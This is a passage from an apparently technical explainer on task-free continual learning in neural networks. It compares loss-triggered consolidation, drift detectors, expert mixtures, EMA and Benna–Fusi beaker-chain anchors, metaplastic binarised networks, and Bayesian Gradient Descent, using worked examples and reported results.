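|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no buffer or penalty | 30.7 | 24.5 |
| New adapters and penalty | 31.1 | 32.5 |
| Buffer | 36.3 | 35.4 |
| New adapters, penalty and buffer | 47.1 | 44.2 |

With ten tasks, the adapters and penalty together added almost nothing without the buffer but about 11 percentage points with it. The experiment didn't test the penalty and the adapters separately, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

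### The thresholds change with the problem

The supplement to *Task-Free Continual Learning* lists the settings for each experiment:

| Setting | Television faces | Simulated corridors | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on mean loss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold on variance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Penalty strength λ | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Examples in buffer | 100 | 40 | 30 |

The penalty strength differs by a factor of 200. Some difference is expected because the face and steering networks have different architectures and losses. But anyone running the method on an unfamiliar stream has to find suitable values before most of the data has arrived. For the television series, Aljundi and colleagues chose these values on the first episode of *The Big Bang Theory*, which is realistic if later data resembles that episode.

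Wei and colleagues searched a grid of thresholds for each dataset and chose values from 2.6 to 24.0 for the mean and from 0.02 to 1.0 for the variance. If the thresholds are too low, the algorithm never consolidates, so the penalty never takes effect. Aljundi and colleagues warn that if they are too high, the algorithm consolidates too often, preserves irrelevant information and slows learning.

### When the loss is a poor guide

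**Slow drift** can leave the anchor out of date. Suppose the data in the earlier example changes so gradually that the network keeps up and the window's mean never exceeds 0.29. The algorithm detects no peak, so it never consolidates again. The penalty keeps pulling the weights towards the old plateau, so it resists the drift without protecting anything the network has learned since then.

Fast learning can hide a sudden change in much the same way. If the loss jumps to 0.5 for one delivery and returns to 0.2 for the next four, the mean over all five is only 0.26. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, measured a related effect in an ensemble of decision trees that updates itself on every example. Their detector adds up excess errors and signals a change when the total crosses a threshold. At one setting, it missed 8 per cent of changes that raised the error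 rate by 33 percentage points, but 96 per cent of changes that raised it by 50. The ensemble recovered from the larger changes so quickly that too few errors accumulated. These figures won't carry over to a neural network with a sliding window, but any detector that relies on a learner's errors loses evidence as the learner adapts.

Noisy labels raise the lowest loss that a network can reach. The corridor experiment had three steering directions and a threshold of 0.5 on the mean loss. If 15 per cent of the labels had been switched at random to one of the other directions, even the best possible predictions would have had an average loss of about 0.53, which is above the threshold, so the network could have learned all it could without ever reaching a plateau. Mislabelled examples also tend to keep a high loss, so they would accumulate in the buffer, and the algorithm would measure importance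 on an unrepresentative set of inputs.

Raising the thresholds would allow consolidation but make it less selective. Standard error-based detectors face a similar trade-off. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested several with a simple online classifier. DDM, a common detector, raised false alarms at its default settings in 80 per cent of runs on streams that never changed. Another, Page–Hinkley, avoided false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one family of test streams.

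**Easy but different data** may not raise the loss, and Oda points out that error-based detectors then miss the change. In the algorithm of Aljundi and colleagues, easy examples also rarely enter the buffer, so they have little influence on the importances. This does little harm if the weights that handle the new data are already protected. The danger is greater when classes disappear from the stream. If a stream of all ten digits narrows to the five easiest, the loss falls, although the network may start to forget the other five.

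A change in the mix of classes is hard to detect from individual inputs, because each one still looks familiar. In tests on decision systems built from language models, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that signals based on the model's confidence or internal representations detected at most 1 per cent of such changes. A test on the proportions of predicted labels detected at least 95 per cent of them when the change was at full strength.

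### Monitoring the data instead

Several recent detectors don't rely on the training loss. *LargeMonitor* passes images through a separate, frozen vision network, compares the features of each new batch with those of recent images, and raises an alarm when the similarity stays unusually low. Because the network is frozen, the learner's own progress doesn't affect the features and can't mask a change. Gradual changes are still hard to detect. On one dataset where the classes stayed the same but conditions changed gradually, only the largest vision network, with 6.7 billion parameters, detected every change without error. Smaller networks detected some changes late or missed them.

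*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* uses the Fisher information to estimate the directions in weight space to which a pretrained language model is most sensitive on each batch. If these directions overlap strongly with those of earlier data, the method reuses an existing set of adapter weights. If they overlap moderately, it expands the set, and if they overlap little, it creates a new one. Two consecutive batches must give the same result before the method reuses or creates a set, which reduces false alarms from noise.

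A learner doesn't always need to respond to a change in its inputs. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (2025) describes a test in which the data became concentrated in a different part of a disk while the correct decision boundary stayed the same. A general-purpose detector restarted the learner, which then had to relearn the same boundary.

Real streams also vary from moment to moment, which makes thresholds hard to calibrate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports tests of detectors on two real streams in their original order. Detectors calibrated on shuffled data raised alarms in 68 to 99 per cent of runs with no added change. Recalibrating on data in its original order removed these alarms but left the detectors almost unable to detect added changes.

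Even an accurate detector can respond too late for a weight penalty. Oda's own detector compares changes in the inputs with changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It made no false alarms and missed no changes in 40 runs, but it took between 500 and 1,650 examples to respond. If the network kept training during that delay, an anchor taken when the detector responded would have the same fault as the late anchor in the one-weight example. The learner would need to keep an older copy of its weights and consolidate that instead.

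### Sorting examples instead of finding boundaries

A learner can also group examples without looking for the moment at which one group replaces another. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, used a growing collection of small networks called experts. Each expert k has a classifier, which gives the probability pₖ(y | x) of a label, and a density model, which estimates how probable the input itself is, pₖ(x). The responsibility of an existing expert for an example is proportional to

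Nₖ pₖ(y | x) pₖ(x),

where Nₖ is the number of examples it has already received. For a possible new expert, the corresponding quantity is

α p₀(y | x) p₀(x),

where p₀ comes from an untrained network and α, the concentration parameter, controls how readily new experts appear. This rule comes from the Dirichlet process, a statistical model for grouping data when the number of groups is unknown.

If an existing expert has the largest responsibility, the existing experts train on the example in proportion to their responsibilities. If the new expert has the largest responsibility, the learner stores the example in a short-term memory. When the memory is full, the learner pauses the stream, trains a new expert on the contents and empties the memory. At test time, the density models determine how much each expert contributes to the answer. The learner needs no anchor to protect old knowledge,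 because unfamiliar data trains a different expert.

On Split MNIST, with one pass through the data, the method reached 93.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.7 per cent for replay from a memory of 500 examples. It reached the same accuracy when neighbouring tasks mixed during gradual transitions. With four passes, assigning examples to experts by their true task labels raised accuracy only from 93.70 to 93.81 per cent.

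This near-tie depends on a suitable α. Lee and colleagues chose a value that produced five experts, matching the number of tasks. A lower value produced 3.2 experts on average and 54.0 per cent accuracy. A higher value produced 14.4 experts and 93.5 per cent accuracy, but needed almost three times as many parameters. Having too few experts therefore hurt accuracy far more than having too many.

On harder images, choosing the right expert becomes a bigger problem than forgetting. When the CIFAR-100 photographs were split into 20 tasks, the classifiers averaged 55.2 per cent accuracy on their own tasks at the end of training, almost exactly their initial score. But the density models identified the right task for only 31.1 per cent of test images, and overall accuracy was 20.1 per cent.

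### Does the detector have to find the right boundaries?

Korte and colleagues object that methods that locate boundaries automatically still need the experimenter to choose a criterion, and that different criteria find different boundaries in the same stream. No single scale is correct, since the same behaviour can count as locomotion, running or extending a leg. The loss thresholds and α are criteria of this kind. So is the alarm threshold in *LargeMonitor*, although its developers say the method needs no tuning for each dataset. On the dataset with gradual changes, lowering that threshold from 6 to 2 units of normal variation raised the detection error from 0 to 159, even with the largest vision network.

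The objection is sound against any claim that a detector discovers the true tasks. But consolidation only requires finding moments when the weights are worth keeping, and these can be useful even if they don't match anyone's division of the stream into tasks. For example, the penalty helped the robot in an arena that never changed, and Lee and colleagues' method lost no accuracy when it created almost three times as many experts as there were tasks.

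Better timing may also bring only small gains. *LargeMonitor* controlled when an existing task-free method trained harder or less hard. The method's average accuracy over a stream of CIFAR-100 photographs rose from 68.2 to 69.9 per cent, but its final accuracy fell from 64.7 to 63.1 per cent.

How precisely a learner must time consolidation depends on the stream. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) argues that moving a boundary slightly matters little where the data changes smoothly, but can matter a great deal near an abrupt change. Abrupt changes are usually the easiest to detect, but under slow drift a loss-based learner may never consolidate again.

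## How can weights be held to their own past at several timescales?

A fixed anchor ties a network to one moment in its past, and an anchor reset before every step exerts no pull at all. An exponential moving average (EMA) lies between these extremes. After each training step, the anchor moves a small part of the way towards the current weights:

a ← βa + (1 − β)θ.

The learner consolidates a little at every step, so it doesn't need to be told when a task ends, but someone must still choose the decay β, which determines how far back the anchor reaches. After n steps, an old value of the weights keeps a share βⁿ of its original influence, so a single average has to favour either recent or distant knowledge. With β = 0.999, the share after 5,000 steps is 0.7 per cent, and almost nothing of the old weights remains in the anchor. With β = 0.9999, the share is 61 per cent, but the last 5,000 steps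 then make up only 39 per cent of the anchor, and the penalty resists much of what the network has just learned.

### What one moving anchor can do

The one-weight network shows the effect. Its weight starts at 0, the best value for task A, and the network then trains on task B, whose best value is 1. As before, the importance is 4, λ is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The table gives the state after 5,000 steps on task B.

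| Anchor | θ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0.200 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| EMA, β = 0.9999 | 0.276 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EMA, β = 0.999 | 0.705 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Reset before each step | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Both moving averages eventually let the weight reach 1. They only set how long that takes.

An analysis by Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, makes the delay precise. They train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and usually adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of the model. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed copy with an EMA. Under a constant gradient, the gap between the weights and the anchor settles at a constant size. It follows from their equations that a weight then moves at a fraction

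(1 − β)/(1 − β + ηλΩ)

of its unpenalised speed, where η is the step size and Ω the importance. With the numbers above and β = 0.999, the fraction is 1/401. A weight with zero importance moves at full speed. An EMA anchor can therefore undo a brief disturbance, but against steady pressure it acts like a lower learning rate for the important weights. The pull also has an upper limit, because the gap grows without bound if ηλΩ exceeds 1 + β.

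Zhang and Ba's method raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent. They also changed how they calculated the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the anchor. The test measured new learning, not retention.

Ma and colleagues compared the anchors more directly by training a separate version of their scene-reconstruction model with each one. They tested each version on views of a scene that it had not received. The table gives the training error and the quality of the predicted views in decibels, where a gain of 3 decibels means half the squared error.

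| Anchor | Training error (× 1,000) | Quality on test views (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.04 | 26.9 |
| Reset for every chunk | 1.71 | 27.0 |
| Fixed at the initial weights | 3.00 | 28.3 |
| EMA | 2.28 | 29.9 |

The reset anchor fitted the training scenes best but did little better on the test than training with no penalty, as its algebra would suggest. The choice of anchor mattered far more than the choice of importance measure. With the EMA anchor, importance measures modelled on elastic weight consolidation, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses all gave scores between 29.8 and 30.0 decibels.

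This test covers a very short history. Each input had only four chunks, and Ma and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the anchor loses half of its old content with each chunk. The model also has to train with the penalty. A version trained on whole sequences, with inputs split into four chunks only at test time, scored 22.0 decibels, well below the version with no penalty.

### How slowly can a weight afford to forget?

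A learner could keep several averages with different decay rates, but it would still need a rule for combining them, and neuroscience provided one. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) studied how synapses, the connections between nerve cells, could store a constant flow of new memories without losing the old ones too quickly. Synapses correspond to the weights of an artificial network.

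In this model, each memory changes a synapse up or down at random. The weight is the sum of all past changes, each multiplied by a factor r(t) that shrinks with the change's age t. If r shrinks slowly, old memories last longer, but so does the noise from all the others. Because the changes are random, the variance of the weight is proportional to Σ r(t)². If r falls as a power of t, this sum stays finite only when r falls faster than 1/√t, so 1/√t is about the slowest decline that keeps the weight within a reasonable range.

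A memory that fades as 1/√t lasts far longer than one held in an EMA. After 50,000 steps, it still has 0.4 per cent of the strength it had after one step, while an EMA with β = 0.999 retains about 2 parts in 10²².

Benna and Fusi obtained the slow decline by modeling each weight as a row of connected beakers. The liquid level in the first beaker is the weight the network uses. Learning adds liquid to this beaker or removes it, and liquid then flows through the tubes between beakers until the levels even out. If the beakers are identical, the liquid spreads like heat along a bar. After t steps it has reached roughly √t beakers, so the level in the first has fallen to about 1/√t.

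A long memory would require a very long row of beakers, so Benna and Fusi merged them into successively larger ones. A row of 31 becomes a chain of five, with capacities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Liquid now crosses the chain too quickly, and the memory fades as 1/t. Making each tube half as wide as the one before it restores the 1/√t decline.

If uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ its capacity and gₖ the width of the tube to the next beaker, each training step makes these changes:

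u₁ ← u₁ + (η/C₁)[Δw + g₁(u₂ − u₁)]

uₖ ← uₖ + (η/Cₖ)[gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)] for k > 1.

Here Δw is the weight change that ordinary learning would make. The last beaker leaks slowly into a reservoir at level zero, which lets the oldest memories fade. With Cₖ = 2ᵏ⁻¹ and gₖ = 2⁻ᵏ⁻², the timescale of beaker k is roughly Cₖ/gₖ, which is 8 steps for the first beaker, 32 for the second, 128 for the third and about 2.1 million for the tenth. The number of beakers needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the length of the longest memory.

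The flow between fast and slow variables has to run in both directions. Benna and Fusi showed that unconnected variables can also produce the 1/√t decline, but only with so many slow ones that new memories start out much weaker. In the connected chain, the number of memories that a group of N synapses can hold grows almost in proportion to N, compared with at best √N in earlier models.

### The chain is a series of penalties

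The beakers seem far removed from the penalties of elastic weight consolidation, but the two have the same form. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, proved this by collecting the first-beaker values of all the weights into a vector U₁, the second-beaker values into U₂, and so on. Each Uₖ is a complete copy of the network's weights. They then wrote down the loss

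L(U₁) + ½ Σₖ gₖ‖Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁‖²,

where L is the ordinary training loss. Only two terms of the sum contain a given copy Uₖ in the middle of the chain. Their gradient with respect to Uₖ, with its sign reversed, is

gₖ₋₁(Uₖ₋₁ − Uₖ) + gₖ(Uₖ₊₁ − Uₖ).

This is exactly the flow into beaker k. A gradient step of size η/Cₖ on each copy therefore reproduces the beaker updates, and L supplies the learning term Δw for the first copy. (The leak corresponds to one more term, which pulls the last copy towards zero.)

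So the network trains under a quadratic penalty whose anchor is the second copy. That copy has an anchor of its own in the third, which moves more slowly still. With only two beakers and no leak, the second one follows

u₂ ← (1 − ηg₁/C₂)u₂ + (ηg₁/C₂)u₁,

which is an EMA of the weight. A single EMA anchor with a penalty is thus the shortest possible chain.

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, warn against minimising the whole loss with Adam, which the proof might seem to justify. Adam rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. This destroys the differences in speed that the capacities and tubes create, so the flow between beakers needs plain gradient steps.

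### Two beakers, step by step

Suppose the first beaker has capacity 1 and the second has capacity 10, the tube has width 0.1, the step size is 1 and there is no leak. Both start empty. Learning briefly raises the level in the first beaker to 1 and then stops. At each step, the first level falls by a tenth of the difference between the two levels and the second rises by a hundredth of it. The total amount of liquid, u₁ + 10u₂, stays at 1, so both levels settle at 1/11, or about 0.09.

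If learning keeps the first beaker at 1 for 100 steps, the second rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63. The total is then 1 + 6.34 = 7.34, and after learning stops both levels settle at 7.34/11, or 0.67.

| Steps after learning stops | Weight after a momentary rise | Weight after 100 steps at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The weight starts at the same value in both columns. Only the hidden second beaker shows whether a change is passing or established. The chain protects changes that have lasted, so it needs no separate estimate of importance.

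The second beaker can also restore a value that new training has overwritten. Suppose that, after the 100 steps at 1, new data holds the weight at 0 for ten steps and then stops affecting it. Liquid flows back from the second beaker, and the weight rises to 0.52. If the new data holds the weight at 0 for 100 steps instead, it recovers only to 0.21. Recovering from longer interruptions requires larger beakers further down the chain.

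Judging a weight's importance by how long it has kept its value has a weakness. The value may persist because training on the data keeps reinforcing it, or because no recent example has used the weight. The chain consolidates the weight in the same way in either case.

### Reinforcement learning with complex synapses

Benna and Fusi assumed that changes to a weight are random, uncorrelated, and as often upward as downward. Training on a changing stream breaks this assumption because successive gradients tend to push a weight the same way. This left open whether the chain would help a working network. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath first tested this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), using agents that learn from reward.

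Their agents used Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The simplest agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid and kept its estimates in a table. The reward was in one corner for 10,000 episodes, then in the opposite corner for the next 10,000, and so on for 24 periods. A successful policy for one corner leads the agent away from the other. The researchers gave each table entry a chain of three beakers.

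After the first switch, every agent took a long time to find the new reward. At later switches, the ordinary agent was still slow, while the agents with beakers returned to short routes much faster. When the reward was in one corner, the visible estimates reflected only that corner, but the deeper beakers still held high values near the other corner.

One version of the agent also addressed the problem of unused weights by letting liquid flow down the chain faster for entries the agent had recently used. This version found the reward fastest after a switch.

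A table stores each estimate separately, whereas every weight in a neural network contributes to many estimates. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a network of two hidden layers and 30 beakers for every weight. The agent alternated between Cart-Pole, in which it balances a pole on a moving cart, and Catcher, in which it catches falling fruit. It switched games every 20,000 episodes, for 40 periods in all. The researchers measured how long the agent took to regain a set score, such as 450 out of 500 on Cart-Pole.

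The researchers tried ordinary networks with several learning rates, and all of them could learn either game from scratch. After training on Catcher, however, they often failed to regain the required score on Cart-Pole before the period ended. The network with beakers regained it quickly every time. On Catcher, it was sometimes slower than the others in the first few periods but later became faster. It also matched or beat an ordinary network at period lengths from 2,500 to 160,000 episodes.

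The beakers received no signal when the game changed, but the rest of the agent did. Every layer had separate gains and biases for each game, so the game's identity was always available to the network. The agent also emptied its store of past experiences and restarted exploration at each switch. The ordinary networks had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that a fully task-free agent would do as well. Relearning time is also a more lenient test than accuracy on an old task without further practice.

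A third experiment has only one task, which avoids the first of these problems. The agents learned Cart-Pole from each new experience as it arrived, without storing old ones. None of the ordinary networks learned and kept a consistently good policy, while the network with beakers learned to play perfectly in most runs. The researchers suggest that a skilled player keeps the pole upright, so it stops practising what to do when the pole tilts and has forgotten how to recover when it eventually makes a mistake. In the game Catcher, the player meets a wide range of situations however well it plays, and the ordinary network learned slightly faster than the one with beakers.

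These games are small, and in early trials with larger networks on Atari games, agents with beakers struggled to match the scores of ordinary agents. In 2024, Zenke and Laborieux still considered it an open question whether the approach would scale to harder problems.

Chua and colleagues have since tested the chain on more demanding simulated bodies, including a humanoid that learns to walk while its mass changes. The mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy wave with no task boundary to mark. Elastic weight consolidation and the chain both earned more reward than methods that restore plasticity by resetting parts of the network. Earlier masses recur as the wave repeats, which favours a learner that retains what it learned about them.

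Chua and colleagues gained more by applying the chain to the weights that predict which features of the environment the agent will encounter, rather than to those that estimate total reward. How much a chain helps evidently depends on what the weights represent.

### Hidden weights in binarised networks

A simpler rule exists for binarised networks, in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Gradient descent can't make small changes to such a weight, so the training algorithm keeps a hidden real number h for each one, and the network uses only the sign of h. The weight is +1 whether h is 0.3 or 3, but a much smaller update can flip it when h is 0.3.

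Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks*, used this hidden number to protect weights from change. Metaplasticity means that a synapse's history affects how easily it can change again. They drew on the cascade model from neuroscience, in which repeatedly strengthening a synapse that is already strong makes it harder to weaken but no stronger.

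Their rule leaves an update alone if it pushes h further from zero. If the update pushes h towards zero, the rule multiplies it by

1 − tanh²(mh),

where m sets the strength of the protection. With m = 1.35, the value used in the main experiments, the factor is 0.24 at h = 1, 0.018 at h = 2 and about 0.001 at h = 3.

This works because the size of h reflects how much the weight matters. The loss depends only on the sign of h, so a gradient that favours +1 keeps pushing h upward even after the sign is right. If a weight matters little, the pushes tend to alternate in direction and h stays near zero. For a simple quadratic loss, h provably grows faster the more the loss would rise if the sign flipped.

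They tested the rule on six sets of scrambled handwritten digits. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Uses boundaries | First task | Last task | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | 9.2 | 97.4 | 24.3 |
| Learning rate divided by ten for each new task | Yes | 71.1 | 93.9 | 79.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Yes | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| Metaplastic rule | No | 96.9 | 97.3 | 96.9 |

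The metaplastic rule matched elastic weight consolidation without any information about task boundaries, in a large network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each. In smaller networks trained on up to ten tasks, elastic weight consolidation made better use of the available weights.

The rule also cannot release a weight once h is large. When Laborieux and colleagues trained a network on ten tasks, it stayed accurate on the first ones but did worse on the last, which is the beginning of catastrophic remembering. They tried the Benna–Fusi chain as a remedy, but applying it directly gave no proper memory. They attribute this to the strong correlations between successive updates. After they modified the flow between the hidden variables, the network learned the newest task best and gradually forgot the oldest.

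Another experiment divided a set of clothing photographs into 60 parts and trained on one part at a time. The metaplastic network did as well as an ordinary binarised network with access to all the photographs throughout training. But every part contained all ten types of clothing, so the stream changed much less than it does when whole classes disappear.

The rule doesn't transfer to ordinary networks with real-valued weights, where the same procedure kept no more than three of the six digit tasks above 90 per cent. An important weight in such a network settles at its best value and stops growing, so its size is a poor measure of its importance.

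*Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) sets each weight's learning rate from a slowly fading sum of that weight's recent changes. The larger the sum, the lower the learning rate. Like Bayesian methods that set learning rates from uncertainty, this slows a weight down without pulling it back to an earlier value. The method also gives the network a code for each task, so it isn't task-free as a whole.

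### The price of a longer memory

The most obvious drawback is storage. Online elastic weight consolidation keeps three numbers for each weight, and the deep networks of Kaplanis and colleagues kept 30. For a billion weights at four bytes per number, that is 120 gigabytes instead of 12. Benna and Fusi found that slower beakers need less precision, and in one simulation the slowest needed only two levels. Nobody tried to use this to save storage in these reinforcement-learning experiments.

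The added running time can be modest. When Kaplanis and colleagues combined 64 beaker updates into one, training took 1.5 to 2 times as long as without beakers. This shortcut limits how wide the first tube can be, because too large a combined flow would overshoot and make the levels oscillate.

**The timescales** also have to be set before training. The shortest was roughly 100,000, 600 and 100 updates in the three experiments. For the grid, the researchers matched it to the approximate number of updates between task switches, so the settings relied on some knowledge of the task length. Benna and Fusi's model tolerates large errors in the sizes of beakers and tubes, and a long chain covers such a wide range of timescales that its exact settings should matter less than the decay of a single EMA. But a chain can also include timescales longer than the training run. In the deep networks, the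 return flow from each deeper beaker was opened only after the beaker had time to fill with real experience. On this schedule, at least the deepest twelve of the 30 beakers never influenced the weight.

The chain's most basic limitation is that it measures distance between weights, which is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Consider a unit that outputs its total input when this is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers exactly the same, yet the chain would resist the change. A tiny shift in a sensitive weight, however, could ruin an old skill while producing almost no pull. The standard chain treats these weights alike because it gives every weight the same capacities and tubes. It therefore shares the drawback of the equal penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried, but less severely, because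 its anchor eventually moves toward the new weights.

Kaplanis and colleagues suggested adjusting the flow for each weight according to an existing importance measure. In 2019, they instead kept the chain of networks but replaced the distances between weights with differences between the networks' outputs, a method they call policy consolidation.

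## Can uncertainty about each weight replace boundaries?

The beaker chain gives every weight the same protection, whether or not an old skill depends on it. A Bayesian learner protects each weight according to how certain it is of that weight's value. Elastic weight consolidation uses this idea, but it estimates the certainty only when a task ends. Bayes' rule doesn't require that delay, because the posterior after any batch of data can serve as the prior for the next, whether or not the two come from the same task.

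Zeno and colleagues built Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD) on this in 2018. BGD gives each weight a Gaussian distribution, whose mean μ is the current best estimate of the weight and whose standard deviation σ is the uncertainty about it. BGD updates both after every batch and stores nothing else, so it needs less memory than online elastic weight consolidation.

### From Bayes' rule to a learning rate

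Suppose that a weight has mean m and standard deviation v before a batch arrives, and that L(θ) is the loss on the batch. The new Gaussian should fit the batch without moving further than necessary from the old one. BGD therefore looks for the μ and σ that minimise

log(v/σ) + [σ² + (μ − m)²]/(2v²) + E[L(θ)].

The first two terms measure how far the new Gaussian is from the old one (up to a constant, they are the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In the last term, E is the average over weights drawn from the new Gaussian. Each such weight has the form θ = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number. If g is the gradient of L at that θ, the slopes with respect to μ and σ are both zero when

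(μ − m)/v² + E[g] = 0

−1/σ + σ/v² + E[gε] = 0.

Solving for μ gives

μ = m − v²E[g].

This is ordinary gradient descent, except that the weight's own variance v² replaces the learning rate. An uncertain weight takes large steps and a certain one takes small steps. Solving the other equation, which is quadratic in σ, gives

σ = v√(1 + (½vE[gε])²) − ½v²E[gε].

The gradients on the right depend on the new μ and σ, which haven't been computed yet, so BGD uses the old values. It samples several networks, usually ten, from the old Gaussians, computes the gradient in each, and averages g and gε over them.

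### Why the variance falls where the loss is curved

The sign of E[gε] shows whether the gradient tends to rise or fall as the weight increases. In a valley of the loss, the gradient rises, so E[gε] is positive and σ shrinks. Where the loss is flat, the gradient doesn't depend on the weight, so E[gε] is zero and σ stays the same. Near a peak, the gradient falls, so E[gε] is negative and σ grows, which helps the weight move away.

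For small σ, E[gε] is approximately Hσ, where H is the curvature of the batch's loss with respect to this weight. Substituting this into the equation for σ gives a simple rule:

1/σ² = 1/v² + H.

The inverse variance, or precision, therefore grows by the curvature of the loss on each batch. Precision serves the same purpose as the running importance in online elastic weight consolidation, but BGD accumulates it during ordinary training, without a separate pass over a task's data.

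BGD's steps keep getting shorter as evidence accumulates, which makes its mean an average over the whole stream. It therefore avoids the mistake of resetting the anchor before every step, even though its anchor m is always the latest mean.

In the one-weight network, a reading from task A has curvature 4 and a reading from task B has curvature 1. If the weight starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its initial precision is 100. After 1,000 readings from A and 1,000 from B, exact Bayesian updating gives a precision of 100 + 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,100 and a mean of about 1,000/5,100, or 0.196. Elastic weight consolidation reached 0.2, but only when its anchor was taken at exactly the right moment. The Bayesian result does not depend on the order of the readings, so a slow transition from A to B would not change it.

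In a real network, the match is only approximate. The loss isn't quadratic, and the curvature for one weight changes as the others move, so the precision includes curvature measured at earlier values of the weights.

### Tasks that fade into one another

Zeno and colleagues tested BGD on continuous permuted MNIST, in which ten tasks of scrambled digits gradually replace one another. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units and used the same ten outputs for every task. It trained on roughly 9,400 batches of 128 images per task.

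Methods that normally act at a task switch had to act at every batch instead. This was too slow for most of them but was feasible for online elastic weight consolidation and Memory Aware Synapses. BGD outperformed both. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2020) reports a final average accuracy on this stream of 93.4 per cent for BGD's update rule and 77.8 per cent for plain gradient descent.

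They also tested abrupt but unannounced switches, using a smaller network with 100 units in each hidden layer. The table gives the average accuracy after ten tasks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 76.9 |
| Adagrad | 82.4 |
| Memory Aware Synapses, updated at every batch | 84.6 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation, updated at every batch | 85.1 |
| BGD | about 88 |

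Adagrad, a general-purpose optimiser rather than a continual learning method, achieved about half of BGD's gain over plain gradient descent. It divides each weight's step by the square root of that weight's accumulated squared gradients, so, like BGD, it slows down the weights that have received the strongest gradients. A good part of BGD's advantage may therefore come from learning rates that decline separately for each weight.

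The accuracy of the adapted version of elastic weight consolidation depended heavily on the strength of its penalty, ranging from 40.5 to 85.1 per cent at one learning rate. If the anchor had been reset immediately before each gradient step, the strength would have had no effect, so the adaptation must have left some distance between the weights and the anchor. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best accuracy over all ten tasks, which a learner on a real stream could not do.

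The standard deviations changed largely as the theory predicts. In a 2018 experiment with abrupt switches, most weights stayed near their initial σ of 0.06 after the first task, while a small fraction fell far below it. That fraction grew with each further task. A weight whose σ falls from 0.06 to 0.001 learns 3,600 times more slowly, because its learning rate is proportional to σ².

### FOO-VB: weights that vary together

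BGD treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights. The data can determine the sum precisely but not the difference. BGD then assigns low uncertainty to both weights and slows their updates, even though raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would leave the output unchanged. This restricts changes that the network could have used to learn a new task.

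The 2020 paper addresses this with the Fixed-point Operator for Online Variational Bayes (FOO-VB), which extends the same derivation to Gaussians in which weights can vary together. In its general form, a covariance matrix replaces the separate variances. BGD is the special case in which every covariance between different weights is zero.

A full covariance matrix is far too large to store. For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, which has 160,000 weights, the matrix would take about 95 gigabytes. Zeno and colleagues therefore approximated it with two small matrices that together take 1.2 megabytes. One describes how weights vary together across the layer's rows, and the other describes how they vary together across its columns.

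This version lost only about 2 per cent in average accuracy over ten tasks with abrupt transitions, and less than 1 per cent when the transitions were gradual. After the sequence with abrupt transitions, it was almost as accurate on the first task as a network trained on that task alone.

The main drawback of the structured version is that it trains slowly. It needed 2,500 random networks for each batch, compared with ten for BGD, and it also has to decompose several matrices in every layer. Even with ten random networks, a training step took 0.68 seconds, compared with 0.029 seconds for BGD and 0.0024 for plain gradient descent. Each random network took 0.002 seconds to run, so running all 2,500 in sequence would add about five seconds to every step.

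### When certainty only grows

Both methods add up evidence and never discard any. If a weight has constant curvature H, its precision after t batches is 1/σ₀² + Ht, where σ₀ is its initial standard deviation. Its variance therefore approaches

σ² ≈ 1/(Ht).

This is the right behaviour when all the data comes from one unchanging source, since one more reading should barely change an average over many. On a changing stream, it leads to catastrophic remembering. If the one-weight network first received a million readings from task A, a thousand readings from task B would move it only to 0.00025. In a larger network, new tasks can still use weights with little curvature, but each task leaves fewer of them. Repeated passes over the same data worsen the problem, because the update treats every pass as new evidence.

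In *Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty*, Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023) observed the effect on 100 permuted digit tasks that changed gradually, with 20 passes over the data for each task. They compared BGD with an early form of their own method, which stops the variance from shrinking indefinitely. After ten tasks, BGD had forgotten slightly less than their method. After 100 tasks, BGD's accuracy on the latest ten had dropped by around 6 per cent, while their method still learned almost as well as at the start.

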